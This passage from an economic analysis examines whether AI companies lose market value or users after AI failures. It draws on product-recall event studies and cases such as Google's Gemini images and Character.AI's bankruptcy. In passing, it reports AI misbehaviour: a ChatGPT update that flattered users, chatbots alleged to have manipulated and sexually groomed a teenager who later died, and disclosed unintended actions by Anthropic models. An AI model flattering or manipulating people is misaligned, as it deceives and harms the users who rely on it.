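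Companies lost 6.72% on average when they recalled products that could kill or severely injure someone, compared with 0.54% when the fault broke a rule but was unlikely to hurt anybody. Drug companies lost 4.60%, and 24 of the 46 most dangerous recalls were of drugs, so it is hard to separate fear of the hazard from the cost of losing a medicine that took a decade to develop. Companies that recalled a product before anyone reported harm lost 1.1%, and those that waited lost 2.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

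Across 21 food recalls, Bernon and colleagues found an average loss of only 0.16%, which was indistinguishable from zero. With so few recalls, the true average could be anything from a loss of about 1% to a gain of 0.7%. They suggest that food companies sell so many brands and products that a problem with one hardly affects the whole business. The same could be true of Alphabet or Microsoft. An effect is even harder to detect in a single case. NERA, an economics consultancy, found no statistically detectable effect of Mattel's 2007 toy recalls on the company's value.

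*Product Recall*, a recent review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, reports that no one has yet combined all these studies in a meta-analysis. The estimates in the review range from a loss of 0.24% to a loss of 17.36%, and some studies found no effect or even a gain. The 17.36% figure is from a study by Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin, but Bernon and colleagues give that study's estimate as 10.57%. The studies covered in *Product Recall* use only American data, mostly on cars, food and consumer goods.

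### Whether the losses deter

A loss to shareholders deters carelessness only if it outweighs what the company gains by being careless. Bromiley and Marcus write the expected gain from selling a defective product as:

G = I − P × C

Here I is the extra income from selling the product with the defect, P is the probability of a recall and C is what the recall would cost the company. If G is positive, a company that cares only about money will sell the defective product.

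The numbers come from the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank that Ford recalled in 1978. Fixing the tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 per car in 1981 dollars, or $16.5 million to $34.5 million for 1.5 million cars. Ford had also rushed the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43, and a delay of five to eight months to fix the tank would have cost it $12.4 million to $20.1 million in profits. Ford avoided both costs but paid $23.6 million to $33.6 million in legal costs, so it gained between $5.3 million and $21.0 million by not fixing the tank.

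Bromiley and Marcus estimated the cost of a recall at $27 million by multiplying the average share price fall of 0.64% by Ford's market value of $4.2 billion. At that cost, the defect would be unprofitable only if the chance of a recall were above 20% on the low estimate of Ford's gain, or almost 80% on the high one. The actual chance was probably lower than either. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of NHTSA's 29 requests for a recall of American vehicles led to any recall, and many defects never prompted a request.

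Even a large average loss might not influence managers who never calculate it. About 40% of the recalls in the sample coincided with a rise in share price, and no more of the individual falls were statistically significant than would be expected by chance. A manager who saw only a few recalls might conclude that investors did not mind them. Bromiley and Marcus mention a Ford financial officer who noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. The anecdote is plausible but weak evidence of how managers think in general.

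A more serious weakness of the calculation is that Bromiley and Marcus apply the average loss for all major recalls, 0.64%, to a recall of 1.5 million cars. For Ford, any recall of more than 20,000 cars counted as major. They also estimate that the recall directly cost Ford between $33.8 million and $150.8 million, which is more than the $27 million they calculate that shareholders lost. Most of the range comes from lost sales. The low estimate assumes that Pinto sales fell by 5% for a month. The high estimate counts the 33,000 fewer Pintos that Ford sold in the following year, plus the bonuses it paid dealers to sell the rest.

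If shareholders instead lost seven times the direct cost, as Jarrell and Peltzman's results imply, the defect would become unprofitable once the chance of a recall exceeded about 2%. That threshold is probably too low, because seven times the high estimate of direct cost is more than $1 billion, a quarter of Ford's value. But the direct costs alone put the threshold at about 15%, so it must be well below the 80% that Bromiley and Marcus calculated.

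The Pinto may also be a poor example to generalise from. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) points out that the famous cases had unusually heavy litigation and press coverage. It adds that the legal consequences of a design decision may take decades to emerge, and the managers who made it may have retired by then.

Jovanovic takes a position between the two camps, accepting that the reputational loss is large but arguing that it is still too small. In this model, buyers can't observe how careful a company is, so they pay for the care they expect. The company can save money by being less careful, and its price does not fall until a defect appears. Its best level of care is:

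x = (v − k) + c

Here x is the company's effort to avoid defects, v is its current value, k is the value of a company without a reputation, and c is the direct cost of a recall. So v − k is the value of the company's reputation, which it loses if it has to recall a product.

Jovanovic estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of American makers of transport equipment between 1978 and 2007. This made companies more careful, but buyers' welfare still reached only 26% of the level possible if buyers could observe care and companies could promise it in a contract. Closing the gap would take a tax on each recall equal to about 60% of an average company's value, and a subsidy for production. These figures rely on the twelvefold loss that Jovanovic attributes to Jarrell and Peltzman. If the real loss is smaller, reputation deters carelessness even less.

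### Whether companies learn

In Jovanovic's equation, a company makes the least effort immediately after a recall, because it has no reputation left to lose. It becomes more careful only as its reputation recovers. eBay sellers behave somewhat like this, since their sales drop after a first bad review and further bad reviews then arrive faster.

Carmakers seem to do the opposite. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 makes of car, such as Lexus and Buick, from 1995 to 2011. The makes belonged to 14 companies and accounted for about 95% of passenger car sales in the United States. The data had one observation per make per year, 459 in total, of which 75 had no recall.

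The researchers measured the size of a make's recalls as the number of cars recalled in a year divided by its sales in the previous year. They looked at reliability a year later, using a survey that counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days. A year after that, they counted new recalls and injuries from accidents caused by vehicle faults. Makes with larger recalls went on to have more reliable cars, fewer injuries and fewer recalls.

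The effects are small, however. An increase of one standard deviation in recall size, or about four extra years' worth of sales, was followed by 3.9 to 6.7 fewer injuries per million cars sold, from an average of about 70. The number of later recalls fell by 0.3 to 0.4, from an average of about seven a year. So even a huge recall reduced injuries by no more than a tenth, and an ordinary one would hardly have changed them.

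Kalaignanam and colleagues analysed changes within each make, so permanent differences between makes, such as Porsche and Dodge, cannot explain the result. They also controlled for events that affected all makes in a given year and for each make's own recent history. The results held when they treated each company as one unit, although the statistical significance was weaker.

The study is still observational, and learning is only one possible explanation for its results. A recall repairs dangerous cars already on the road, which would reduce injuries even if the company learned nothing. A make that recalls everything it knows to be faulty will have fewer known faults left to recall. New managers might also order a large recall and improve the factories at the same time, in which case the recall would not have caused the improvement.

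The reliability scores are the best evidence of learning, because they cover all of a make's new models, including those it never recalled. But when Kalaignanam and colleagues accounted for reliability, the estimated effect of recall size shrank by only 13% for injuries and 14% for later recalls. The rest of the effect could come from learning that the survey did not detect, or from the repairs.

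The more important limitation for AI companies is that the study can't show whether cars became safer because of the bad publicity from a recall or because of the legal duty to fix the fault at the company's expense. If publicity was enough, AI companies should learn from their failures too. But if carmakers improved mainly because the law made them trace and repair each defect, an AI company might learn very little from a chatbot scandal that carries no such duty.

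Car makes whose models shared more parts, platforms and factories improved more after recalls, presumably because one fix carried over to many cars. An AI company that builds all its products on one model might benefit in the same way. Reliability improved clearly after larger recalls only among makes with a poor reputation for quality. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a company from criticism and makes it complacent. If they are right, the most admired AI companies may be the slowest to learn from their failures.

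### Customers and bystanders

The losses from recalls may not carry over to AI failures that harm people who are not customers. The economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott measured reputational loss by taking the fall in a company's market value after news of misconduct and subtracting its fines, damages and other legal costs. In a 1993 study of corporate fraud, they found that legal costs explained only a small part of the fall. In 2005, with Eric Wehrly, they used the same method on companies that had broken environmental laws and found that the fall was about as large as the legal penalties, which left almost no reputational loss.

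The two cases differ in who is harmed. A cheated customer can stop buying, and others who hear about it may demand a lower price or go elsewhere. People living downstream of a polluting factory may be much worse off, but they have no purchases to withdraw, and the factory's customers still get the same steel or paper as before. A company that harms third parties therefore pays mainly what courts and regulators require.

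A car recall mostly concerns danger to the buyer, so the large reputational loss that Jarrell and Peltzman found fits this account. So does the significant loss that Maréchal and colleagues found after data breaches. For AI, the same reasoning leads to different predictions depending on who is harmed:

| Person harmed | Example | Predicted reputational loss | Other likely costs |
|---|---|---|---|
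| Paying customer | A law firm whose AI tool invents a court case | Large | Refunds and contract claims |
| Free user | A teenager who gets dangerous advice from a free chatbot | Moderate, if paying users fear the same | Lawsuits |
| A customer's customer | A job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects | Small, unless employers get sued | Discrimination claims |
| Bystander | A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake | Near zero | Fines, damages and forced restrictions |

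If these predictions are right, companies' concern for their reputations will do little to prevent the kind of harm that makes up most of the record for generative AI, because few of the victims in the incidents Li and colleagues studied had used the system involved. Companies would have a financial reason to prevent such harm only where the law gave them one.

A company that harms a bystander can still lose customers if the harm reveals a fault that could hurt them too. A passenger who reads that a driverless taxi has hit a pedestrian may worry about the safety of their next ride. Businesses may also avoid a supplier whose name has become embarrassing, and some people will leave out of disgust. To test the prediction, a researcher would have to estimate the legal costs that investors expected at the time and compare them with the fall in the share price. If a deepfake scandal reduced a company's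 market value by far more than the likely fines, damages and lost sales from new restrictions, Karpoff and Lott's distinction would not hold for AI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

No American agency runs a recall programme for chatbots like the one NHTSA runs for cars, although AI inside a car or a medical device falls under the recall rules for that product. So nobody outside the company has to decide whether a chatbot is defective, how many people the defect affects or whether the repair works. Researchers also lack the official announcements that make recalls convenient to study, and have to rely on newspapers.

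The meaning of "recall" is becoming less clear. In *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall*, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that America's drug regulator uses five different terms for seemingly similar actions, including "correction" and "market withdrawal". They expect more confusion as more products run on software. A carmaker that fixes brakes in a workshop has clearly recalled the car, but a company that replaces a chatbot's dangerous instructions overnight may never announce the change.

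Such a fix is also far cheaper than a car recall. Parts and labour for the 1.5 million Pintos cost an estimated $32.6 million to $43.1 million. More than 30% of car owners who receive a recall notice never bring the car in, whereas an AI company can update a chatbot for all its users at once, without any action from them. This is good for safety when the fix works, but it removes much of the direct cost that deterred carmakers.

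A cheap fix lowers C in Bromiley and Marcus's equation, and competition between AI companies may raise I, because releasing a model a few months before a rival could be worth far more than Ford gained by rushing the Pinto. Deterrence would then depend mostly on lawsuits and lost customers. A quick fix can also be superficial. Replacing a car's fuel tank removes the old one permanently, but a chatbot that stops giving a dangerous answer to one question may still give it when someone words the question differently.

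Harm from AI is also harder to trace. An engineer can examine a burnt car and find the leaking tank. If someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, a court may have to decide how much the chatbot contributed compared with illness, family troubles or other influences. AI also has no equivalent of injuries per million cars sold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's products became safer after a failure.

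Customers could put more pressure on AI companies than on carmakers because switching is easier. The owner of an unsafe Pinto had to find a buyer for it and pay for another car, while someone who no longer trusts a chatbot can open a competitor's in another tab. Recall studies might therefore underestimate how quickly an AI company loses users after a frightening failure, although those users can come back just as easily.

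## Do share prices fall when a company's AI fails?

Share prices do fall on average, although only a few studies have tested this and the typical loss is probably small. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms* (Dong, Zeng and Aroles, 2026) found the same for 181 incidents between 2018 and 2024, in which a total of 205 US-listed companies violated accepted ethical norms in developing or using AI.

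The sample sizes give a rough idea of how large these losses must have been. If returns after AI failures vary as much as they did in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study of cyber incidents, an average three-day loss must exceed about 0.7% to be statistically significant with 120 failures, or 0.5% with 205 companies. Losses of that size would be similar to those after car recalls. They could also lose their statistical significance, as the cyber losses did when Maréchal and colleagues corrected for clustering and event-induced variance. Clustering is a particular concern in Dong and colleagues' sample because some incidents involved several companies.

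Share prices can fall slightly after AI news even when nothing has gone wrong. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, found an average three-day return of −0.176% across 526 AI announcements by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index. So part of a small fall after an AI failure may reflect general doubts about the company's AI plans.

Song and colleagues found larger losses at small companies than at large ones, which matches the pattern after cyberattacks. Losses were also larger in more recent years, perhaps because investors have learned to take AI failures seriously or because AI has become more important to the companies' revenue. Changes in press coverage could also explain the trend. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) analysed 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found that investors reacted more strongly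 when influential media reported the story.

Accuracy failures cost companies the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits Karpoff and Lott's distinction, because wrong answers mainly hurt customers, while unfair decisions often hurt other people. Privacy's third place is harder to explain, since data breaches were the costliest cyber incidents in Maréchal and colleagues' sample. But parts of the ranking may be due to chance, because the 120 failures average only about 30 per type. If returns vary as much as before, two types would have to differ by almost two percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

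Dong and colleagues found that unintentional incidents hurt share prices more than intentional ones. A company that deliberately collects data it shouldn't may profit from it, and investors may expect it to keep the profit. An accident brings in no money and suggests that the company can't control its product.

Fines seem to move share prices less, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and treated the offences as unethical uses of AI. It measured each company's CAR from five trading days before the fine to five after. Only three of the 31 CARs were significantly negative, and the paper concluded that markets do not react to this kind of misconduct.

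A count of statistically significant cases is not very informative, because one company's shares move too much at random over eleven days. The 31 cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) average −2.1%, slightly worse than the 1–2% loss that Méndez-Suárez and colleagues give as usual after corporate misconduct. The standard error of the average is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 5% to a small gain.

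Even the significant cases are doubtful. Google's parent lost 8.85% of its value, or tens of billions of dollars, around a €5 million fine dated March 11, 2020, when stock markets worldwide were crashing because of the pandemic. Companies with several fines lost less around each one, as one would expect if investors already expected more fines, but Meta alone accounts for four of the 31 cases.

### A 21% loss at five financial companies

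*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger loss than other studies, with an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% after AI incidents at five American banks and financial services companies.

| News | Number of cases | Average return | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI announcements by European companies | 526 | −0.18% | Keil and colleagues |
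| Cyber incidents | 776 | −0.30% | Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali |
| Large data protection fines | 31 | −2.1% | Méndez-Suárez and colleagues |
| Recalls of products that could kill or severely injure | 46 | −6.72% | Bernon and colleagues |
| AI incidents at financial companies | 5 | −21.04% | Durongkadej and colleagues |

Ordinary fluctuations cannot explain an average loss of 21%. If each company's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the average CAR of five companies over eleven days has a standard deviation of 2.2%, and the reported loss is more than nine times that. A single collapse is also unlikely to explain it, because if four of the companies had lost nothing, the fifth would have needed a CAR of −105%. So something serious almost certainly happened to at least two of them.

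It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. A bank worth $50 billion would have lost more than $10 billion, far more than most AI incidents could plausibly cost in refunds, fines and lost customers. AI does seem to cost banks some money directly. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) found that large American banking groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, system failures and problems with clients. But the study compared banks by how much they had invested and didn't look at the days around an incident, so it doesn't explain a sudden fall of a fifth.

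Durongkadej and colleagues also found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than those without. These companies may have been weak before the incidents. A struggling company's shares fall further on any bad news, as Chrysler's did after recalls, and a struggling lender is likely to have other bad news in the same week. In the banking panic of March 2023, shares in several American lenders fell by more than a fifth in one day. Two companies in that sort of trouble would be enough to produce a huge average fall in a sample of five.

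Another reason to doubt the 21% figure is that other financial companies lost only 0.13% over three days. Many banks use similar software for similar tasks, so investors who believed that an AI failure could destroy a fifth of a bank's value would have had good reason to sell shares in other banks too. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI failure costs a bank.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

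Banks often use AI that another company built. Allmendinger and colleagues use the EU AI Act's distinction between a system's "provider", roughly the company that develops and supplies it, and its "deployer", the organisation that uses it in its work. The same failure can affect the two very differently.

One reason is size. If a faulty customer service chatbot costs $50 million, a deployer worth $5 billion loses 1% of its value, while a provider worth $3 trillion would lose less than 0.002% by paying the same amount. Customers also tend to blame the company they deal with. If an airline's chatbot promises a traveller a refund that doesn't exist, the traveller will complain to the airline and may never find out whose model the chatbot runs on. The deployer also usually can't repair the model, so it can only switch the chatbot off or wait for the provider to fix it.

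Investors seem to hold companies responsible for their suppliers' failures. Dong and colleagues found that a company's AI ethics incidents also lowered the share prices of its business customers. *The impact of supplier sustainability risk on shareholder value* (Kim, Wagner and Colicchia, 2019) covers 196 cases in other industries where a supplier's misconduct or faulty products reflected on an American company that bought from it. The buying companies lost an average of 1.00% of their market value, more than carmakers typically lose after recalling their own cars.

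The provider could still be worse off than the deployer in some cases. A company that sells only AI has no advertising or software business to offset the loss, and one faulty model can affect thousands of deployers on the same day. A direct test would compare the abnormal returns of the provider and the deployer after the same failure. But a loss at a provider as large as Microsoft would probably be too small to detect, so the test would show a loss only for the deployer.

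### Alphabet and the Gemini images

After Bard's telescope error, the best-known failure by an AI provider was also Google's. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot generated racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures. It also gave no verdict on whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk had done more harm to history. Google admitted it had "missed the mark" and paused the image feature on Thursday, February 22.

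Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 4.4% during trading the following Monday, a loss of more than $70 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. Nairametrics (2024) put the day's loss at about $90 billion, or 4.5%, and Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a loss of $96.9 billion, or 5.4%, since Thursday's pause. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods.

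The main indexes hardly moved on Monday, so almost all of the fall was abnormal. Even if the S&P 500 had lost 0.5%, the abnormal return would be about −4.0%, using the beta of 1.09 from the Bard case. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, the t-value is −2.6. The loss was smaller than after the Bard error but still too large to treat as normal daily variation.

However, the pause had been public for two trading days before the big fall, so the usual two-day event window would have ended on Friday and missed it. Investors may have needed the weekend to decide that some strange pictures mattered to a company that depends on search advertising. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, made that connection in a note that Bloomberg quoted on Monday, warning that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI", which would give its competitors an opening.

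If this is what worried investors, they were reacting more to Google's position against its rivals than to the images. A one-day fall in July 2026 supports this reading. According to Webull's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today*, Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% after reports that a new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would be several months late because it was not good enough at writing software. The delay harmed nobody, yet the shares fell by the same percentage as after the images. A manager comparing the two days would see no financial reason to delay a product for more testing.

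AI that works well can also lower share prices if it threatens a company's earnings. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) followed 31 companies through several pieces of news about AI's abilities. Around one of these, on February 24, 2026, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue was most at risk if AI sped up the replacement of old computer systems.

### Whether the loss lasts

Alphabet's shares recovered within a month. On March 18, after reports that Apple might build Gemini into the iPhone, they closed above their price before the pause. By the end of April, strong quarterly results and the company's first dividend had lifted its market value above $2 trillion, while the S&P 500 was almost unchanged from late February.

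A share price can recover after a failure and still be lower than it would have been without the failure. Suppose a failure pushes a share from $100 to $95, and the share then rises 10% with the market over the next six months, to $104.50. A newspaper may report that the share has recovered, because it is above $100. But it would have reached $110 without the failure, so shareholders are still 5% worse off.

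In an event study, a loss lasts if the abnormal returns after the initial fall add up to about zero, and reverses if they add up to a gain about as large as the fall. By this standard Alphabet's loss reversed, since its shares rose while the market was flat. But the Apple reports and the dividend explain the rise at least as well as investors changing their minds about the images, and the shares might have risen even higher without the scandal.

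Statistical tests can rarely show whether a fall in a company's share price lasts. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, returns over 60 trading days have a standard deviation of 11.6%. This variation is large enough to hide whether a 4.5% loss has lasted in full or disappeared completely.

A share price can fall and then recover without investors having overreacted. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a failure will drive users away and cost the company 45% of its value. The shares should then fall by 4.5%. If the users stay, the price recovers, but the original estimate may still have been reasonable. Oxford Economics, a consultancy that helped draft a framework for calculating the cost of AI incidents, notes that a lack of data makes such risks hard for investors to quantify.

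A lasting fall in the share price gives managers a good reason to prevent the next failure, because it means that investors expect lower profits. A brief fall mainly hurts shareholders who have to sell that week, or a company that is issuing new shares, so an executive who can't sell for another three years may lose nothing.

### What investors feared on September 14, 2026

Technology shares fell in September 2026 after AI executives warned about the technology. On Saturday, September 12, after incidents involving AI agents and alarming demonstrations of models' hacking abilities, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI executives agreed. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq slid 1% on Monday. It closed down 0.56%, and the S&P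 500 closed down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of the news, had no listed shares at the time. But investors could trade shares in other AI developers and in the companies that sell them chips, and the possible explanations for the fall imply different price movements for these two groups.

| What investors had in mind | Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Chipmakers |
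|---|---|---|
| The cost of AI failures | Fall most | Fall less |
| Stricter regulation of AI developers | Fall | Fall if it slows development |
| Less spending on data centres | Hold steady or rise | Fall most |

The third prediction fits best. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory chip makers Micron and Sandisk about 5% (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). By late morning, Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Amazon, another big buyer of chips, was an exception and fell 1.6%. At the close, technology companies in the S&P 500 were down 1.67%, while communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79%.

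Gil Luria, the analyst who had criticised Google's rushed Bard announcement, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slows, the big technology companies can stop building data centres and profit from those they already have. Their cash flow rises, while Nvidia loses orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and others could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. In both explanations, the warnings are good news for some AI developers, which would make little sense if investors had been estimating the cost of AI failures.

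Fear of regulation is harder to rule out, because a government could order the slowdown that cuts spending on chips. Shen (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI rules makes investors demand a higher return from companies exposed to AI, which would lower their share prices. Alphabet and Meta are heavily exposed, but their shares rose. Either investors did not expect much new regulation, or they expected the savings on data centres to outweigh it.

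Other news that day could account for much of the fall in the overall market. Oil prices climbed after Saudi Arabia shut down an important pipeline, long-term interest rates rose, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that Wednesday at 88%. However, these events don't explain why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell. Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) reported that AI-linked shares had also dropped in early trading in Asia, hours before New York opened.

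The pattern of the falls is more striking than their size. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market, its abnormal return was only about −2.3%, within the normal range for one day. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no lab had announced it would stop training models. If most investors agreed, Nvidia's modest fall may have reflected a small chance of a much larger loss.

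## Do users leave, and do private AI companies lose value?

There is little sign that users leave an AI product in large numbers after a failure, and the biggest private AI companies became far more valuable during years of bad publicity. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million a year later, even as bereaved families sued its maker, OpenAI. The chatbot company Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion, did file for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families sued it over the deaths of minors. But its accounts suggest that it would have been in serious trouble without any lawsuits.

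### How to value a company without a share price

A private company's valuation is the price per share that investors agree to in a funding round, multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose a scandal hits a company between two funding rounds a year apart, and its valuation rises by 60% while those of its rivals double. The press will report a gain, although the company has lost a fifth of its value relative to its rivals. A company in trouble can also postpone its next round, so that its last published valuation predates the loss.

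Employee share sales, in which staff sell existing shares to outside investors, provide an extra valuation between funding rounds. But the company usually decides when the sale happens and who may buy, and it has an incentive to wait until bad news has passed.

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, is more reliable because the company may be liable for false statements, but it can still mislead a hasty reader. Anthropic's shows a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the loss arose because the company's shares had risen in value, which increased what it owed on notes that convert into shares. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

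App downloads and web traffic are imperfect measures of use. Downloads count new users but not those who leave, and a scandal can raise them by making people curious. Web traffic falls when users move from the website to the app. It also counts visits rather than people, so one keen user can add dozens of visits. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* gives about 184 million visits a month to Character.AI's website in late 2025. A court notice from American states, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), puts its monthly users at just over 20 million.

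The number of weekly users is the best of these measures, but companies choose when to announce it, typically when it reaches a round number. A company that is losing users can stop announcing it. The definition of a user also varies. In *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, Rijo (2026) found three descriptions of the company's users in one set of court filings: about 163 million current and past users, "tens of millions" of users, and consumers who "number in the millions". All three may be true of different groups, but anyone who compared the first figure with a later monthly count would wrongly conclude that many users had left.

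### ChatGPT's growth through its failures

OpenAI and its executives announced the user figures below. The valuation for October 2025 comes from an employee share sale, and the other two come from funding rounds.

| Date | Weekly users | Valuation | Failure in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | | |
| March 2025 | 500 million | $300 billion | |
| April 2025 | | | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users |
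| Early August 2025 | 700 million | | |
| Late August 2025 | | | The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | $500 billion | |
| November 2025 | | | Seven more lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and delusions |
| February 2026 | 900 million | | |
| March 2026 | | $852 billion | |

ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month between March and early August 2025, a period that includes the flattering update, and kept growing at that pace over the next two months despite the first lawsuit. A mass departure would be visible in these figures, but they are so sparse that a loss of a few million users could easily be missed.

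After October, ChatGPT's growth slowed to just over 20 million users a month. The November lawsuits are one possible cause. Another is competition from Google, which released a much stronger model that month. In December, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside the company to improve ChatGPT. A third possible cause is that ChatGPT already reached a tenth of the world's population, so there were fewer new users left to gain.

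Growth also slowed at Google's Gemini app, ChatGPT's main rival, which should have grown faster if the lawsuits had driven people to it. Google reported 450 million monthly users in July 2025, 650 million in October and 750 million in early February 2026, so its monthly gain halved at about the same time as ChatGPT's. Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, so their totals are not comparable, but the similar slowdown suggests a cause that affected both products. The lawsuits could still have put some people off chatbots altogether.

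OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between October 2025 and March 2026, but that of Anthropic, its closest private rival, more than doubled over roughly the same months, from $183 billion in September to $380 billion in February. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, who spend heavily on AI. That is a simpler explanation for the gap than a hidden penalty for failures.

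### Why people do leave

The best-documented departure of users from ChatGPT came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic had just lost its own Pentagon work by insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

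If the 295% increase lasted one day, it added only about three ordinary days' worth of removals. Some people who removed the app may have kept their accounts and continued using the website. Still, the episode shows that users can switch chatbots within hours if they are angry enough, and that an outside firm can detect it when they do. They were angry about OpenAI's choice of customer rather than a failure of ChatGPT itself. By contrast, use of the Grok chatbot grew during the scandal over its sexualised images.

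Customers also respond to ordinary disappointment with a product. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered weak by the company's standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to several Claude models that people disliked, concerns about how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and an impressive new model from OpenAI. On October 9, after the quarter had ended, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, so that disclosure cannot explain the slowdown.

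### The rise and fall of Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021. People used it to chat with "characters", most of which other users had created. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology and hire both founders and dozens of other employees.

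That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate exchanges with the company's chatbots. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" him. Families filed three more lawsuits in the month she testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Disney demanded that the company remove all Disney characters. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General quotes Disney's claim that the chatbots were "extraordinarily damaging Disney’s reputation and goodwill".

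On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. This was a substantive response, since anyone could check whether the chats had stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to pressure from lawmakers and to the lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited questions from regulators.

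Character.AI and Google settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026, but Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its app went to auction on December 1 with an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a two-week-old company. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the bidder's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors.

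Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had once wanted its characters off the platform, agreed to pay another $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims. Both sales still need court approval, and hearings are planned for December 7 and 8.

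The two bids add up to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. But nobody can attribute the missing 95% to the failures, because investors set that valuation 19 months before the first lawsuit, at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT. Bankruptcy auctions also tend to produce low prices, since the seller can't wait for a better offer. 42 state attorneys general were also trying to block this sale, and the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

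### Whether the lawsuits bankrupted it

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a declaration to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures, which come to these monthly amounts:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
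| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
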